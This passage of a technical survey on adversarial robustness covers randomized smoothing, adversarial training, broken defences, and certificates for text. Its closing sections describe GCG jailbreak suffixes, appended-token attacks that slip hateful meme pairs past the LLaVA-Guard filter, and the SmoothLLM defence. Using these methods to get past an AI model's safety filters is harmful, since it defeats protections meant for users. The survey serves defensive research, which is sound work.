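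The simplest approach is to train the base classifier on noisy images, as both Lecuyer and colleagues and Cohen and colleagues did. SmoothAdv, by Salman and colleagues, adds attacks to the training. For each training image, it searches for a small change that reduces the probability of the correct class averaged over several noisy copies, then trains the network on noisy copies of the changed image. Cohen and colleagues had tried maximizing the average error on individual noisy copies, which targets the base classifier rather than the smoothed one, and found it ineffective. Ordinary adversarial training of the base classifier also produced noticeably worse certificates than SmoothAdv. With all of these methods, the certificate still comes from the sampling procedure, not the training.

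*Denoised Smoothing* (2020) puts a denoiser, a network that removes noise, in front of an unmodified classifier. The theorem applies to the denoiser and classifier as a single base classifier, so the certificate remains valid even if the denoiser works badly. The original version used custom-trained denoisers, and its results were poor.

Carlini and colleagues replaced the custom denoiser with a diffusion model, an image generator trained to remove Gaussian noise of many strengths. Their method scales the noisy image to match the diffusion model's input format, picks the step in the model's noise schedule that corresponds to σ, runs the model once, and passes the result to an ordinary classifier, without retraining either model.

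The following table shows certified accuracy on ImageNet at three L2 radii, with clean accuracy in brackets. Each entry uses the best noise level for that radius.

| Base classifier | Radius 0.5 | Radius 1.5 | Radius 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on noise | 49% (67%) | 29% (57%) | 12% (44%) |
| SmoothAdv | 56% (65%) | 37% (54%) | 20% (40%) |
| Custom denoiser | 33% (60%) | 6% (38%) | not reported |
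| Diffusion denoiser | 71% (83%) | 38% (77%) | 13% (60%) |

The diffusion method's advantage at radius 0.5 comes partly from better classifiers, which were trained on much larger image datasets. The denoiser also matters. On CIFAR-10 with σ = 0.5, an ordinary classifier correctly classified 60.1% of images denoised by a diffusion model trained only on that noise level, and 72.3% when the diffusion model was trained on the full range of levels.

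At radius 3.0, the diffusion method falls behind the best earlier method in the same comparison, which certified 23.4%. Carlini and colleagues suggest that when an image is extremely noisy, the diffusion model invents content, sometimes from the wrong class. Running the model repeatedly, as an image generator normally does, made this worse because each step adds more noise and invented detail. A more advanced sampler without the added noise did better than a single run, but needed 35 runs for each noisy copy.

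*Confidence-aware Denoised Fine-tuning of Off-the-shelf Models for Certified Robustness* (2024) fine-tunes the classifier only on denoised images that it already classifies confidently, to address content invented by the denoiser. It reports the best certified accuracy of any denoised smoothing method at all L2 radii on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. In 2025, Delattre and Cao still used Carlini and colleagues' results to illustrate the state of the art on ImageNet.

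Deterministic methods still certified fewer images than randomized smoothing in 2026, at least at larger radii. On ImageNet at radius 1, the diffusion method certified 54.3% of images in 2022, while LipNeXt certified 22.4% in 2026. On CIFAR-10, the diffusion method with a fine-tuned classifier certified 65.5% at radius 0.5, while LipNeXt certified 55.8% at the smaller radius of 0.42. The smoothing results benefited from pretrained classifiers, so the comparison isn't entirely fair to LipNeXt.

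### Noise against accuracy

The choice of σ involves a trade-off that better base models can soften but not remove. These are the ImageNet results of Carlini and colleagues for each noise level:

| σ | Clean | Radius 0.5 | Radius 1.0 | Radius 1.5 | Radius 2.0 | Radius 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 82.8% | 71.1% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 77.1% | 67.8% | 54.3% | 38.1% | 0% | 0% |
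| 1.0 | 60.0% | 50.0% | 42.0% | 35.5% | 29.5% | 13.1% |

The zeros occur because the number of samples limits the certified radius. Carlini and colleagues used 10,000 samples per image, so even if every sample gets the same label, the radius cannot exceed 3.2σ, which is 0.8 for the first row and 1.6 for the second. To certify any images at radius 2.0, they had to use σ = 1.0, which lowers clean accuracy by 23 points compared with σ = 0.25.

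Choosing σ separately for each image, with less noise where the image is hard to recognize, is a possible remedy, but *Intriguing Properties of Input-dependent Randomized Smoothing* (2021) shows that it works poorly when images have many pixels. The attacked image might get a slightly different σ from the original, and the length of the noise is enough to identify which σ was used. On an ImageNet picture, the noise has a length of about 194.0 at σ = 0.50 and about 197.9 at σ = 0.51, and at either setting the length varies by only about 0.35 between draws. A worst-case classifier could therefore distinguish the two noise levels almost perfectly and answer differently for each. To prevent this, σ has to be nearly constant over the region being certified, which removes most of the benefit of adjusting it.

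### L-infinity attacks on large images

The Gaussian theorem certifies a radius in L2 distance. An attacker who can change each of *d* pixel values by up to ε can move the image by an L2 distance of up to ε√*d*, so a certified L2 radius of *R* guarantees an L-infinity radius of only *R*/√*d*.

An L2 certificate can still give a useful L-infinity guarantee on CIFAR-10, where each image has 3,072 values. The common L-infinity target of 8/255 corresponds to an L2 radius of 1.74, and SmoothAdv certified about a quarter of images at a radius of 1.75. For an ImageNet image, the same target corresponds to an L2 radius of 12.2. Even if the classifier gave all 100,000 noisy samples the same label, certifying that radius would require noise with σ = 3.2, more than three times the full range of a pixel value.

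*Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness* (Kumar, Levine and colleagues, 2020) showed that replacing Gaussian noise with another kind doesn't help much, provided the noise is independent and identically distributed across pixels. The argument uses a hostile base classifier whose output depends only on the sum of all pixel values. The attack adds ε to every pixel, which shifts the sum by *d*ε. The noise in the sum has a standard deviation of only σ√*d*, because independent errors partly cancel. The attack therefore moves the sum by ε√*d*/σ standard deviations. For an ImageNet picture with ε = 8/255 and σ = 0.5, that is 24 standard deviations, so the classifier can detect the shift almost every time. The best possible L-infinity radius therefore shrinks in proportion to 1/√*d*, the same rate as for Gaussian noise. For uniform noise the limit is even lower,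 proportional to 1/*d*.

In *Random Smoothing Might be Unable to Certify ℓ∞ Robustness for High-Dimensional Images*, Blum, Dick and colleagues (2020) reached a similar conclusion for any noise distribution, including noise that is correlated between pixels. Certifying a fixed L-infinity radius requires noise whose variance, in 99% of the pixels, grows in proportion to the total number of pixels. With enough pixels, the noise hides the content of the image.

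Both results apply to certificates that hold for every possible base classifier. A real network is unlikely to behave like a detector of total brightness. A method that inspects the network can take advantage of this, but smoothing can't because it uses only how often the network gives each answer.

For L2 attacks, Kumar and colleagues find no such penalty for larger images. Cohen and colleagues even argue that larger images tolerate more noise, because averaging neighbouring pixels reduces it. For example, shrinking an image from 224 to 56 pixels across by averaging each 4×4 block of pixels reduces noise of σ = 0.5 to σ = 0.125.

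### Running cost and access to the model

Cohen and colleagues took 110 seconds to certify one ImageNet image on a graphics card of the time. The diffusion method of Carlini and colleagues processes 825 noisy CIFAR-10 images per second on a much faster card, so 100,000 samples for one image take about two minutes, and the full test set of 10,000 images would take two weeks. Prediction without a certificate is much faster. Using 100 noisy copies, Cohen and colleagues classified an ImageNet image in 0.15 seconds, with 65% accuracy.

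*Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) replaces much of the sampling with a calculation. It approximates the network near the image by a linear function and uses this to calculate how the noise affects the class probabilities. The paper reports certification almost ten times faster than standard smoothing, with higher certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. However, the linear approximation requires knowing how the network's outputs change with its inputs, which standard smoothing does not.

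Randomized smoothing is attractive for language models mainly because it does not require access to a model's internals. The proof uses only the counts of the answers, so anyone who can send inputs to a model and read the outputs can certify its smoothed version. This made smoothing the first candidate for certifying language models, and Robey's work on jailbreaks includes SmoothLLM, a randomized defence of this kind. Computation time is a more serious problem for language models, because a model that takes one second per answer would need about 28 hours for 100,000 samples.

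Text also needs a different kind of noise, such as deleting random tokens. *Certified Robustness under Heterogeneous Perturbations via Hybrid Randomized Smoothing* (Delattre, Wu and colleagues, 2026) explains that the worst-case argument still applies, but the simple formula doesn't. With Gaussian noise, the ranking of images by probability ratio is continuous, so the worst classifier can stop at exactly 90%. With random edits, many altered texts can have exactly the same ratio, and the calculation has to split the tied group.

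Randomized smoothing can combine both kinds of noise to certify a safety filter for text-image pairs in which each part is harmless alone but the combination is not. Certifying the text and the image separately would not be enough, because an attacker who changes both could stay within each certified limit and still get the pair past the filter.

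## Adversarial training and the attacks that test it

Adversarial training attacks a network throughout its training and teaches it to classify the attacked images correctly. Unlike the methods of the last two sections, it gives no certificate, so all the evidence that it works comes from attacking the finished network. Some bad defences have therefore looked good because the attacks used to test them were weak.

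### The min-max objective

Ordinary training adjusts a network's weights to reduce its average loss on the training images. The usual loss is −ln(*p*), where *p* is the probability the network gives to the correct class, so it is 0.11 at 90% and 2.3 at 10%. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, replaced the loss on each image with the worst loss an attacker could cause:

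min over θ of the average over (*x*, *y*) of [ max over δ in *S* of *L*(θ, *x* + δ, *y*) ]

Here θ stands for the weights, *x* for an image, *y* for its label and δ for the attacker's change. *S* is the set of allowed changes, such as all those of at most 8/255 per pixel value. The inner maximization is the attack, and the outer minimization is the training.

If the inner maximum is small for an image, no allowed attack on that image can succeed, but nobody can calculate this maximum exactly for a large network. Certified training instead uses an upper bound on it, computed by bound propagation. Adversarial training uses a lower bound, the loss on the worst image that an attack found, so it may miss worse images.

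### Projected gradient descent

The standard attack for the inner problem is projected gradient descent (PGD), which repeats one small step:

*x*(next) = Π( *x*(now) + α × sign(gradient of the loss) )

Each step moves every pixel value by α in the direction that increases the loss. If this takes a value outside the attack set, the projection Π moves it to the nearest allowed value. The attack of Goodfellow and colleagues takes a single step of size ε from the clean image.

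The small network from the section on bounds has a margin of 2*x*₂ near the input *x*₁ = 1, *x*₂ = 0.5. Suppose an attacker may change each input by up to 0.6 and uses steps of 0.25. Only *x*₂ affects the margin, so the attack lowers *x*₂ to 0.25, then to 0, then to −0.25. The last value is out of range, so the projection moves it back to −0.1. The attack succeeds because the margin is now −0.2, which is also the true minimum.

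In a deep network, PGD might stop at a poor local maximum of the loss. To see how often this happens, Mądry and colleagues attacked each of several images from 100,000 random starting points. The resulting images were far apart, but their losses were tightly clustered, with no outliers. The researchers conjectured that no other attack relying only on gradients would find images with much higher loss. The experiment is good evidence about gradient attacks, but it can't rule out rare high-loss images that gradients don't lead to.

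### The training loop

1. Take a batch of labelled training images.
2. Move each image to a random point in its attack set, then run PGD against the current weights.
3. Calculate how the loss on the attacked images changes with each weight, and adjust the weights to reduce it.
4. Take the next batch and attack the updated network.

Step 3 treats the attacked image as fixed, although changing the weights may change which image is worst. Danskin's theorem justifies this shortcut for smooth functions and exact maxima. Networks with ReLUs aren't smooth and PGD only approximates the maximum, so the theorem doesn't strictly apply, but in practice the loss on attacked images fell steadily.

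The attack in step 2 has to be strong. When Mądry and colleagues trained with single-step attacks and a large ε, the network overfitted to the narrow range of images these attacks produce and had no robustness to PGD. The network also has to be large. Small networks trained against PGD gave every image the same label.

For CIFAR-10 they used seven steps and changes of up to 8/255. An ordinary version of the network reached 95.2% clean accuracy. The adversarially trained one performed as follows:

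| Attack | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 87.3% |
| PGD computed on an ordinary network | 86.0% |
| PGD computed on a separately trained robust copy | 64.2% |
| Single step on the network itself | 56.1% |
| PGD, 7 steps | 50.0% |
| PGD, 20 steps | 45.8% |

A tester could honestly have reported this network's accuracy under attack as 86% or 46%, depending on the attack. RobustBench, a public leaderboard of robust image classifiers, now lists the method at 44.0%, so years of better attacks have lowered the 46% figure by only about two points.

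### TRADES

TRADES, which Zhang, Yu and colleagues introduced in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (2019), splits robust error into two parts. Suppose a network misclassifies 10 of 100 clean images, and an attacker can flip 25 of the other 90. The robust error of 35% consists of 10% clean error and 25% instability. TRADES gives each part its own term:

loss on the clean image + β × (largest change in the predicted probabilities within the attack set)

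KL divergence measures the change, and it is zero when the two sets of probabilities are identical. The second term doesn't use the label, and β sets the size of the penalty for instability.

For example, in a two-class problem, network A might give the correct class, "cat", a probability of 90% on a clean image and 60% after the attack, while network B gives it 70% and 60%. A's clean loss is 0.11 and its divergence is 0.23, while B's are 0.36 and 0.02. A has the lower total at β = 1 (0.33 against 0.38), but B has the lower total at β = 5 (0.46 against 1.24), even though it gives the correct class a lower probability on the clean image.

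In practice, increasing β, the weight on stability, does not always improve robustness. Wu, Song and colleagues varied β for one CIFAR-10 transformer in *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*. Raising it from 2 to 6 lowered clean accuracy from 95.2% to 93.1%, while robust accuracy peaked at 71.3% with β = 3 and then fell to 70.7%.

### Whether accuracy and robustness must conflict

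Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues argued in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (2018) that a robust classifier must lose some accuracy on certain kinds of data. In their example, each label is +1 or −1. One strong feature equals the label 95% of the time. Many weak features, say 10,000, are each a random number with a mean of 0.03 times the label and a standard deviation of 1. Each weak feature is nearly useless alone, but the sign of their average matches the label 99.9% of the time.

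An attacker who can change every feature by up to 0.06 can shift the mean of the weak features from 0.03 to −0.03, so they point to the wrong label 99.9% of the time. The attack hardly changes the strong feature, so a classifier that uses only that feature scores 95% with or without it.

In this example, no classifier can maximize both clean and robust accuracy. An input whose strong feature is +1 and whose weak features point to −1 could be a clean negative example with a misleading strong feature or an attacked positive example, and the two look identical. To get above 95% on clean data, a classifier has to answer −1 on some fraction of these inputs, and it then misclassifies the same fraction of the attacked positives. At 99% clean accuracy, it can get at most 20% of these inputs wrong when they are clean, so it gets at most 20% of them right when they are attacked, which limits its robust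 accuracy to 19%.

The proof is sound, but researchers dispute whether natural images resemble its example. Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues argued in *A Closer Look at Accuracy Versus Robustness* (2020) that they don't. In the common image datasets they measured, images of different classes are more than twice the usual attack size apart, so a classifier that is both accurate and robust exists in principle. This doesn't show that training can find such a classifier from a limited number of images.

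Lack of data explains part of the conflict. Wu and colleagues trained a transformer on the CIFAR-10 training set alone and got 77.2% clean accuracy and 56.9% under 40-step PGD. When 90% of the training data came from an image generator, the figures were 94.4% and 73.8%. Both rose, whereas under a pure trade-off one would fall as the other rose. But Tsipras and colleagues' argument holds even with unlimited data, so this result can't refute it.

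Adversarial training still substantially reduces clean accuracy in current models. Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, compared the clean accuracy of 186 robust models with that of ordinary ones. Where an ordinary model with the same architecture was available, the average loss under L-infinity training was 7.9 points on CIFAR-10, 14.0 on CIFAR-100 and 8.5 on ImageNet. Researchers are still trying to reduce this loss, and *Robust Alignment* (2026) compares its method with eleven recent ones. The evidence supports a real trade-off between robustness and clean accuracy with present methods and data, but does not settle whether the trade-off is unavoidable for natural images.

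### Why many defences only appeared to work

PGD needs a useful gradient, and a defence can remove the gradient without removing the adversarial examples. This is called gradient masking.

Suppose a designer protects the two-pixel classifier from the first section by rounding each pixel to two decimals. A tiny change to a pixel now usually has no effect on the output, so the gradient is zero and PGD never changes the input. But an attacker can compute the gradient as if the rounding weren't there. This gradient still points towards lowering *a* and raising *b*. Changing both by 0.03 gives 1.41 for cat and 1.46 for dog, so the rounded classifier outputs "dog" and is almost as vulnerable as it was without the rounding.

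In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), Athalye, Carlini and Wagner examined nine defences from papers accepted at one machine-learning conference that year. All nine were claimed, without proof, to be robust against attackers with full knowledge of the model. Seven relied on masked gradients, and the researchers broke six of these completely and one partly. The other two used adversarial training.

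They adapted their attacks to each defence. If a defence contained a step with no useful gradient, they ran the real step in the forward pass and substituted a smooth approximation when calculating the gradient, as in the rounding example. If it added randomness, they averaged the gradient over many random draws.

Signs of masking in ordinary test results include a single-step attack beating PGD, an attacker without access to the network beating one who has it, and very large changes sometimes failing to fool the network. Mądry and colleagues mention a paper that reported 70% accuracy with changes of up to 0.7 per pixel, although changes of 0.5 are enough to turn every image the same shade of grey.

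By 2020, designers knew that they should test against adaptive attacks, and many tried. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), took thirteen published defences, most of which came with such tests, and circumvented all thirteen. One of them keeps only the largest activations in each layer and zeroes the rest, so its output jumps as the input changes. RobustBench lists a network of this type with 18.5% robust accuracy under its standard test, 7.4% under a longer attack, and a note that the adaptive attack left a related network with 0.16%. Designers had usually tested in good faith. They attacked the part of the system they expected to fail, and stopped when their attack did. (The same thing later happened with defences for language models.)

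### AutoAttack and RobustBench

AutoAttack, by Croce and Hein (2020), is a fixed set of attacks that needs no tuning. *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2024) lists its parts, which include versions of PGD that maximize different losses, an attack called FAB, and Square Attack, which uses no gradients, so simple gradient masking doesn't stop it. An image counts as robust only if every attack fails on it. According to *RobustBench*, the paper that introduced the leaderboard, AutoAttack lowered almost all the robustness figures that designers had published.

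A fixed set of attacks can't adapt to a new defence. RobustBench acknowledges that adaptive evaluations are valuable but argues that they take too long and are hard to standardize. It therefore restricts which models it accepts, and discourages randomness and optimization loops inside the classifier because these often make gradient attacks harder without making the model more robust. The leaderboard also accepts outside attacks and ranks models by their lowest known robust accuracy.

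This correction affects results at the top of the table. *MeanSparse* (2024) adds an operator to a trained network to suppress small variations in its hidden layers. On CIFAR-10, its robust accuracy under AutoAttack was 75.3%, up from 73.7% for the original network. An adaptive attack then reduced it to 73.1%, slightly below the original. On CIFAR-100, RobustBench likewise lowered the MeanSparse figure from 44.8% to 42.3%, compared with 42.7% for the original network. Bunzel's comparison, published in July 2026, still uses the uncorrected numbers.

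AutoAttack remains the usual test: *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026), from September, describes it as the standard tool.

### The leading results in 2026

These are CIFAR-10 results for changes of up to 8/255, though the TRADES network was trained with a slightly smaller limit. All except the transformer's result come from RobustBench as of April 2026.

| Network | Clean | Robust | Extra training images |
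|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 94.8% | 0.0% | none |
| Mądry and colleagues | 87.1% | 44.0% | none |
| TRADES | 84.9% | 53.1% | none |
| Bartoldson and colleagues | 93.7% | 73.7% | 300 million generated |
| Wu and colleagues (transformer) | 95.8% | 75.0% | 50 million generated |

The leaderboard's top network comes from *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024). *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) still ranked it first in June. The transformer's figures are higher, but they come from its own designers, and RobustBench didn't list the transformer in April.

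Most of the progress since TRADES has come with more data and computation. With the usual ten-step attack, each training step takes about nine times as much computation. Bartoldson and colleagues used over 10²¹ arithmetic operations to train their best network, which classifies images only 32 pixels wide. That is at least a fortieth of their rule-of-thumb estimate for training Llama 7B, an early language model.

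They also estimated from fitted curves that robust accuracy would level off near 90%, and that getting there would take about 10³⁰ operations, or 3,000 years on 25,000 modern graphics cards. People also scored about 90% on the attacked images. In roughly 10% of cases, the attack had altered the image so much that its original label no longer fitted. A classifier that agreed with people about these images would be marked wrong, so 100% robust accuracy is the wrong target.

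On ImageNet, researchers conventionally allow changes of up to 4/255, half the CIFAR-10 limit. The leaderboard's top model in Bunzel's comparison is a MeanSparse network with 78.8% clean and 62.1% robust accuracy. Without MeanSparse, the network's robust accuracy was 59.6%. This gain is doubtful because adaptive attacks cancelled the method's gains on both CIFAR datasets. Wang and colleagues report 71.0% robust accuracy under AutoAttack for a billion-parameter model trained on more than a billion images.

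To make this feasible, they did most of the training on shrunken images with a single-step attack, then switched briefly to full-sized images and three steps. In a smaller trial, starting with one step gave the same 52.5% robust accuracy as starting with three, with half the computation. The brief final stage evidently prevents the overfitting that Mądry and colleagues saw with single-step training.

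All these robust accuracies are upper bounds. RobustBench also includes an older network with a certified robust accuracy of 32.2%, for which AutoAttack gives 32.6%. Its true robust accuracy is therefore known to within 0.4 percentage points, but its clean accuracy is only 44.7%. Nobody has a comparable lower bound for the 73.7% network.

### Training for one distance and attacking under another

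L-infinity training on CIFAR-10 covers changes of up to 8/255 in every pixel value. An attacker with an L2 budget of 0.5 can change a single value by 127/255, about sixteen times that limit, and the training objective doesn't cover the resulting image.

The clearest case is the MNIST network that Mądry and colleagues trained against changes of up to 0.3 per pixel. It also seemed to resist large L2 changes when they attacked it with PGD. But Schott, Rauber and colleagues, in *Towards the First Adversarially Robust Neural Network Model on MNIST* (2018), found it highly susceptible to L2 attacks, including ones that don't use gradients.

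The network's first layer had learned to act as a threshold that sets small values to zero. Most MNIST pixels are almost pure black or white, so the threshold erases a change of 0.3 to a black pixel. It also erases the gradient, so PGD finds fewer adversarial examples than it should. An L2 budget of 1.5 allows an attack to change 25 pixels by 0.3 each, which the threshold removes, or 4 pixels by 0.75 each, which it doesn't. The network was robust to the attack set used in training, but its apparent L2 robustness was partly due to gradient masking.

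Robustness to one kind of attack can partly carry over to others. Wang and colleagues trained only against L-infinity changes, yet their model beat earlier L-infinity-trained models by about 14 points under L2 attacks and 13 under L1 attacks, which limit the sum of all pixel changes. In *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet*, Singh, Croce and Hein (2023) found that small changes in architecture helped even more against these unseen attacks than against the one used in training. However, these attack sets overlap a good deal. An L2 change of 2, the size Wang and colleagues tested, is only 1.3/255 per value if spread evenly over an ImageNet picture. The gains are therefore encouraging for similar attack sets but provide little evidence of robustness to unrelated ones.

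### What made the method work for images

Adversarial training depends on finding adversarial examples with little computation. One forward and one backward pass through the network compute the gradient, which gives the direction in which to move all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image. Estimating the same gradient by changing one value at a time would take more than 3,000 forward passes for every step of PGD.

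The attack set is also small and fixed. If an image leaves the set, clipping its pixel values brings it back. Nearly every image in the set keeps its original label, so nobody has to relabel the attacked images. Training and testing can use the same set.

After several years of broken defences, researchers agree on a strong test for image classifiers, and anyone who finds a better attack can correct the leaderboard. Text has no natural equivalent of a 1/255 step in pixel value, and an attacker who writes to an email assistant can send any message. This makes it much harder to search for attacks during adversarial training of agents, and to test the trained agents.

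## Certificates for edited text and for jailbreak prompts

A certificate for text has to define its attack set by the edits an attacker may make. The choice of edits matters because a single edit can change what a sentence means.

### Attack sets for text

Under the narrowest common definition of allowed edits, each word has a list of synonyms, and the attacker can replace any word with one from its list. This still allows 9¹⁰, or about 3.5 billion, versions of a ten-word sentence with eight synonyms per word.

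In 2019, Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues used interval bounds to certify classifiers against synonym attacks. A neural network represents each word as a list of numbers. For each position in the sentence, the method finds the lowest and highest value of each number across the word and its synonyms, then passes these ranges through the network. A single calculation covers all 3.5 billion sentences. However, the ranges also include combinations that belong to no word, which can make the bound looser than necessary. For example, if a word is (0, 1) and its only synonym is (1, 0), the ranges include (1, 1).

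SAFER, published in 2020, adapts randomized smoothing to the same attack set. It replaces each word at random with one from that word's list and takes a vote over many such copies. Suppose "good" and "fine" each have four equally likely replacements and share three of them. An attacker who swaps "good" for "fine" can shift the vote by at most 25 percentage points, or not at all if the two words share all four replacements.

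Certificates based on synonym lists do not cover attackers who use typos or unrelated words. RanMASK, from 2021, certifies against an attacker who can replace up to *d* words with anything. If the attacker can change up to five words of a 100-word text, a vocabulary of 50,000 words allows more than 10³¹ possible texts.

RanMASK's definition still leaves out insertions and deletions. Adding one word at the start of a text moves every later word by one position, so a position-by-position comparison counts almost the whole text as changed. Edit distance, the attack size that CERT-ED certifies, counts it as one edit because it allows insertions, deletions and replacements. Deleting words at random gives a certificate for edit distance. If the defence deletes each word with 90% probability, it removes every trace of five edits with probability 0.9⁵, or 59%. The remaining text is then the same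 as it would be without the attack, so the attacker can shift the vote by at most 41 percentage points.

All definitions that allow arbitrary replacements include edits that can change the correct answer. For example, replacing "not" with "now" in "The restaurant is not open on Mondays" changes one word (and one letter) but reverses the meaning. If a classifier that decides whether the restaurant is open on Mondays has a certificate for one changed word on this sentence, it must give the same answer to both versions, so it's wrong about one of them. A larger certified radius is normally better for images, because nearly every picture in the usual attack sets keeps its label, but a large radius for text may mean that the classifier ignores words it should use.

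### The randomized-ablation bound

RanMASK hides most of the words in a text at random, classifies what is left, repeats this many times, and takes a vote over the results. Levine and Feizi had earlier used the same technique, called randomized ablation, on image pixels. The certificate follows from a short counting argument.

1. The text has *n* words. The defence keeps *s* of them, chosen at random, and replaces the others with blanks. The attacker has changed *d* words.
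2. Compare the clean text and the attacked text using the same random choice of positions. If the defence keeps none of the changed words, the two blanked texts are identical and the base classifier gives the same answer to both.
3. The probability that the defence keeps at least one changed word is

Δ = 1 − C(*n* − *d*, *s*) / C(*n*, *s*)

where C(*n*, *s*) is the number of ways to choose *s* words from *n*.

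4. The probability of any class can therefore rise or fall by at most Δ. The top class may lose Δ while its rival gains Δ, so the prediction is safe if the top class leads by more than 2Δ.

For a 100-word text with 5 words kept and 5 changed, Δ is 0.23. The top class then needs more than 0.5 + 0.23 = 0.73 of the votes if all the rest go to a single rival. As with images, the software estimates this share from a sample and uses a lower confidence bound.

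The number of words kept determines how many changes the method can certify. For a text of 100 words:

| Words kept | Votes needed for 1 change | Votes needed for 5 changes | Most changes certifiable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 55% | 73% | 12 |
| 10 | 60% | 92% | 6 |
| 20 | 70% | impossible | 3 |
| 50 | impossible | impossible | 0 |

A defence that keeps half the words can't certify even one change, because the changed word appears in half of all copies. The base classifier therefore has to work from a small fraction of the text. That is often enough to recognize the topic of a news article, since many of its words indicate the topic, but not when the answer depends on one word. If the defence keeps 5 words out of 100, 95% of the copies lack a given "not", so it has almost no effect on the vote.

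Short texts are also harder to certify. If each copy of a 20-word review keeps 5 words, a single changed word appears in 25% of copies, and the method can certify at most two changes.

### CluCERT

*CluCERT* (Wang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) applied this approach to ChatGPT-3.5 through its public interface. The method first uses a language model to keep only the most important words. It then makes 1,000 copies of the shortened text, replacing some words with synonyms instead of blanks, and converts each copy into numbers that represent its meaning. It groups similar copies and counts only the votes from the largest group. Discarding copies whose meaning has drifted tends to make the vote more decisive, which raises the certified radius.

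The following table shows the number of changed words certified, averaged over 2,000 texts per task. SelfDenoise is an earlier method that has a language model fill in the blanks.

| Method | Sentiment (SST-2) | News topics (AG News) | Maths problems (GSM8K) |
|---|---|---|---|
| RanMASK | 1.24 | 2.78 | 0.80 |
| SelfDenoise | 1.38 | 3.08 | 0.92 |
| CluCERT | 1.58 | 3.51 | 1.16 |

CluCERT is about 6.8 times as fast as SelfDenoise because it takes synonyms from a dictionary and similar sources instead of generating them with a language model. The model still has to classify hundreds of copies of each text.

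These radii are probably better read as estimates than as guarantees. The proof multiplies Δ by a factor γ, the highest probability that the model changes its answer when a copy includes a changed word. Setting γ to 1 is always safe. Wang and colleagues instead set it to the top class's share of the vote, which assumes that the model's answer is roughly independent of whether the copy includes a changed word. An attacker will look for words that violate this assumption.

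The synonyms also cause a problem in step 2 of the proof, which requires the two altered texts to be identical whenever the defence keeps none of the changed words. They are identical if the defence fills the gaps with blanks or with words guessed from the surrounding text. But a dictionary synonym depends on the word it replaces, so a changed word can still influence the copy after the defence has removed it. The radius also counts changes to the shortened text, and the proof doesn't cover an attacker who influences which words the shortening keeps.

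Taken literally, a certificate for one changed word in a maths problem would cover changing "3 apples" to "4 apples", and a model that kept the same answer would be wrong. The figure of 1.16 makes sense only if the attacker has to preserve the meaning, but the formal definition of the attack set doesn't require this.

CluCERT also improved robustness against actual attacks. On Vicuna, a small open model, two standard word-altering attacks still succeeded in 27% to 41% of cases under CluCERT, compared with 43% to 52% under RanMASK.

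### Text and images together

Hybrid smoothing, which combines random edits to text with Gaussian noise on images, has a sounder proof but certifies robustness only to very small text attacks. In May 2026, Delattre and colleagues published tests of it on the safety filter LLaVA-Guard. They used 400 examples built from hateful memes, each of which the filter classified as unsafe only when given the text and image together. To get a pair past the filter, the attacker can change the image by a limited L2 distance and append a few tokens to the text.

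Averages over the 100 examples for which at least one method gave a certificate were as follows:

| Method | Image radius (L2) | Appended tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Image noise only | 3.99 | 0 |
| Text noise only | 0 | 3.26 |
| Hybrid | 3.76 | 3.07 |

The hybrid's image radius is for attacks that also append one token, so the method loses little by covering both kinds of attack at once. But the averages leave out three quarters of the examples. With less image noise (σ = 0.5), the hybrid method certified 38% of examples against an image change of 0.5 combined with three appended tokens, and almost none against five tokens. When the attacker could change tokens anywhere in the text, the average radius fell to 0.33 tokens. Delattre and colleagues attribute this to the examples, since changing one or two words often makes an unsafe prompt safe.

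The smoothed filter flags a pair as unsafe if more than 0.0046% of its noisy copies, or about one in 22,000, look unsafe. The threshold is this low because the defence replaces each appended token with a probability of only 25%. It replaces all three tokens of a short attack in 1.6% of copies, and in the worst case only those copies still look unsafe, so a majority vote could never certify robustness against such an attack. However, the low threshold also means that the filter flags a harmless pair if a tiny share of its noisy copies look unsafe, and the certificate does not protect against these false alarms.

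Raising the replacement probability to 100% increases the average certified attack length to eight tokens, which is expected because the defence then discards everything the attacker appended. It also reduces the share of examples certified from 71% to 41%.

Certifying one example with 10,000 noisy copies took about 500 seconds on a data-centre graphics card, compared with 156 seconds for image noise alone. A faster version took 44 seconds but certified robustness against somewhat smaller attacks.

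### SmoothLLM and unstable suffixes

An attacker who writes a jailbreak does not have to keep the prompt similar to any other text. The first defences of this kind were developed against attacks that append a suffix to a harmful request. The best known of these attacks, Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), uses a model's gradients to search for a string of mostly meaningless characters that makes the model comply.

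*SmoothLLM* (Robey, Wong and colleagues, 2023) reported that these suffixes are fragile. Randomly changing 10% of the characters in a GCG suffix often reduced its success rate to below 1%. The paper's defence works as follows.

1. Make *N* copies of the prompt and randomly change a fixed share *q* of the characters in each. The defence doesn't need to know where the suffix is, or whether there is one.
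2. Run the model on every copy and have a separate judge decide which answers are harmful.
3. If more than half of the answers are harmful, return one of those. Otherwise return a harmless one.

To calculate how well this works, Robey and colleagues assume that the suffix is *k*-unstable, meaning that the jailbreak fails if at least *k* characters of the suffix change and works otherwise. The probability α that a single copy is safe is then the probability that the random changes alter at least *k* characters of the suffix.

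For example, prompts in the paper's Llama 2 experiments averaged 168 characters, including a suffix that averaged 95. Changing 10% of a prompt that length means choosing 16 characters, of which about nine fall in the suffix on average. α is then 0.78 if *k* is 8, but only about 0.09 if *k* is 12.

Voting then makes the more likely outcome even more likely. With α = 0.8 and ten copies, the vote comes out safe with probability 0.994, since ties count as safe and only five copies need to be safe. With α = 0.4, the same vote comes out safe only 37% of the time, slightly less often than the 40% for a single copy.

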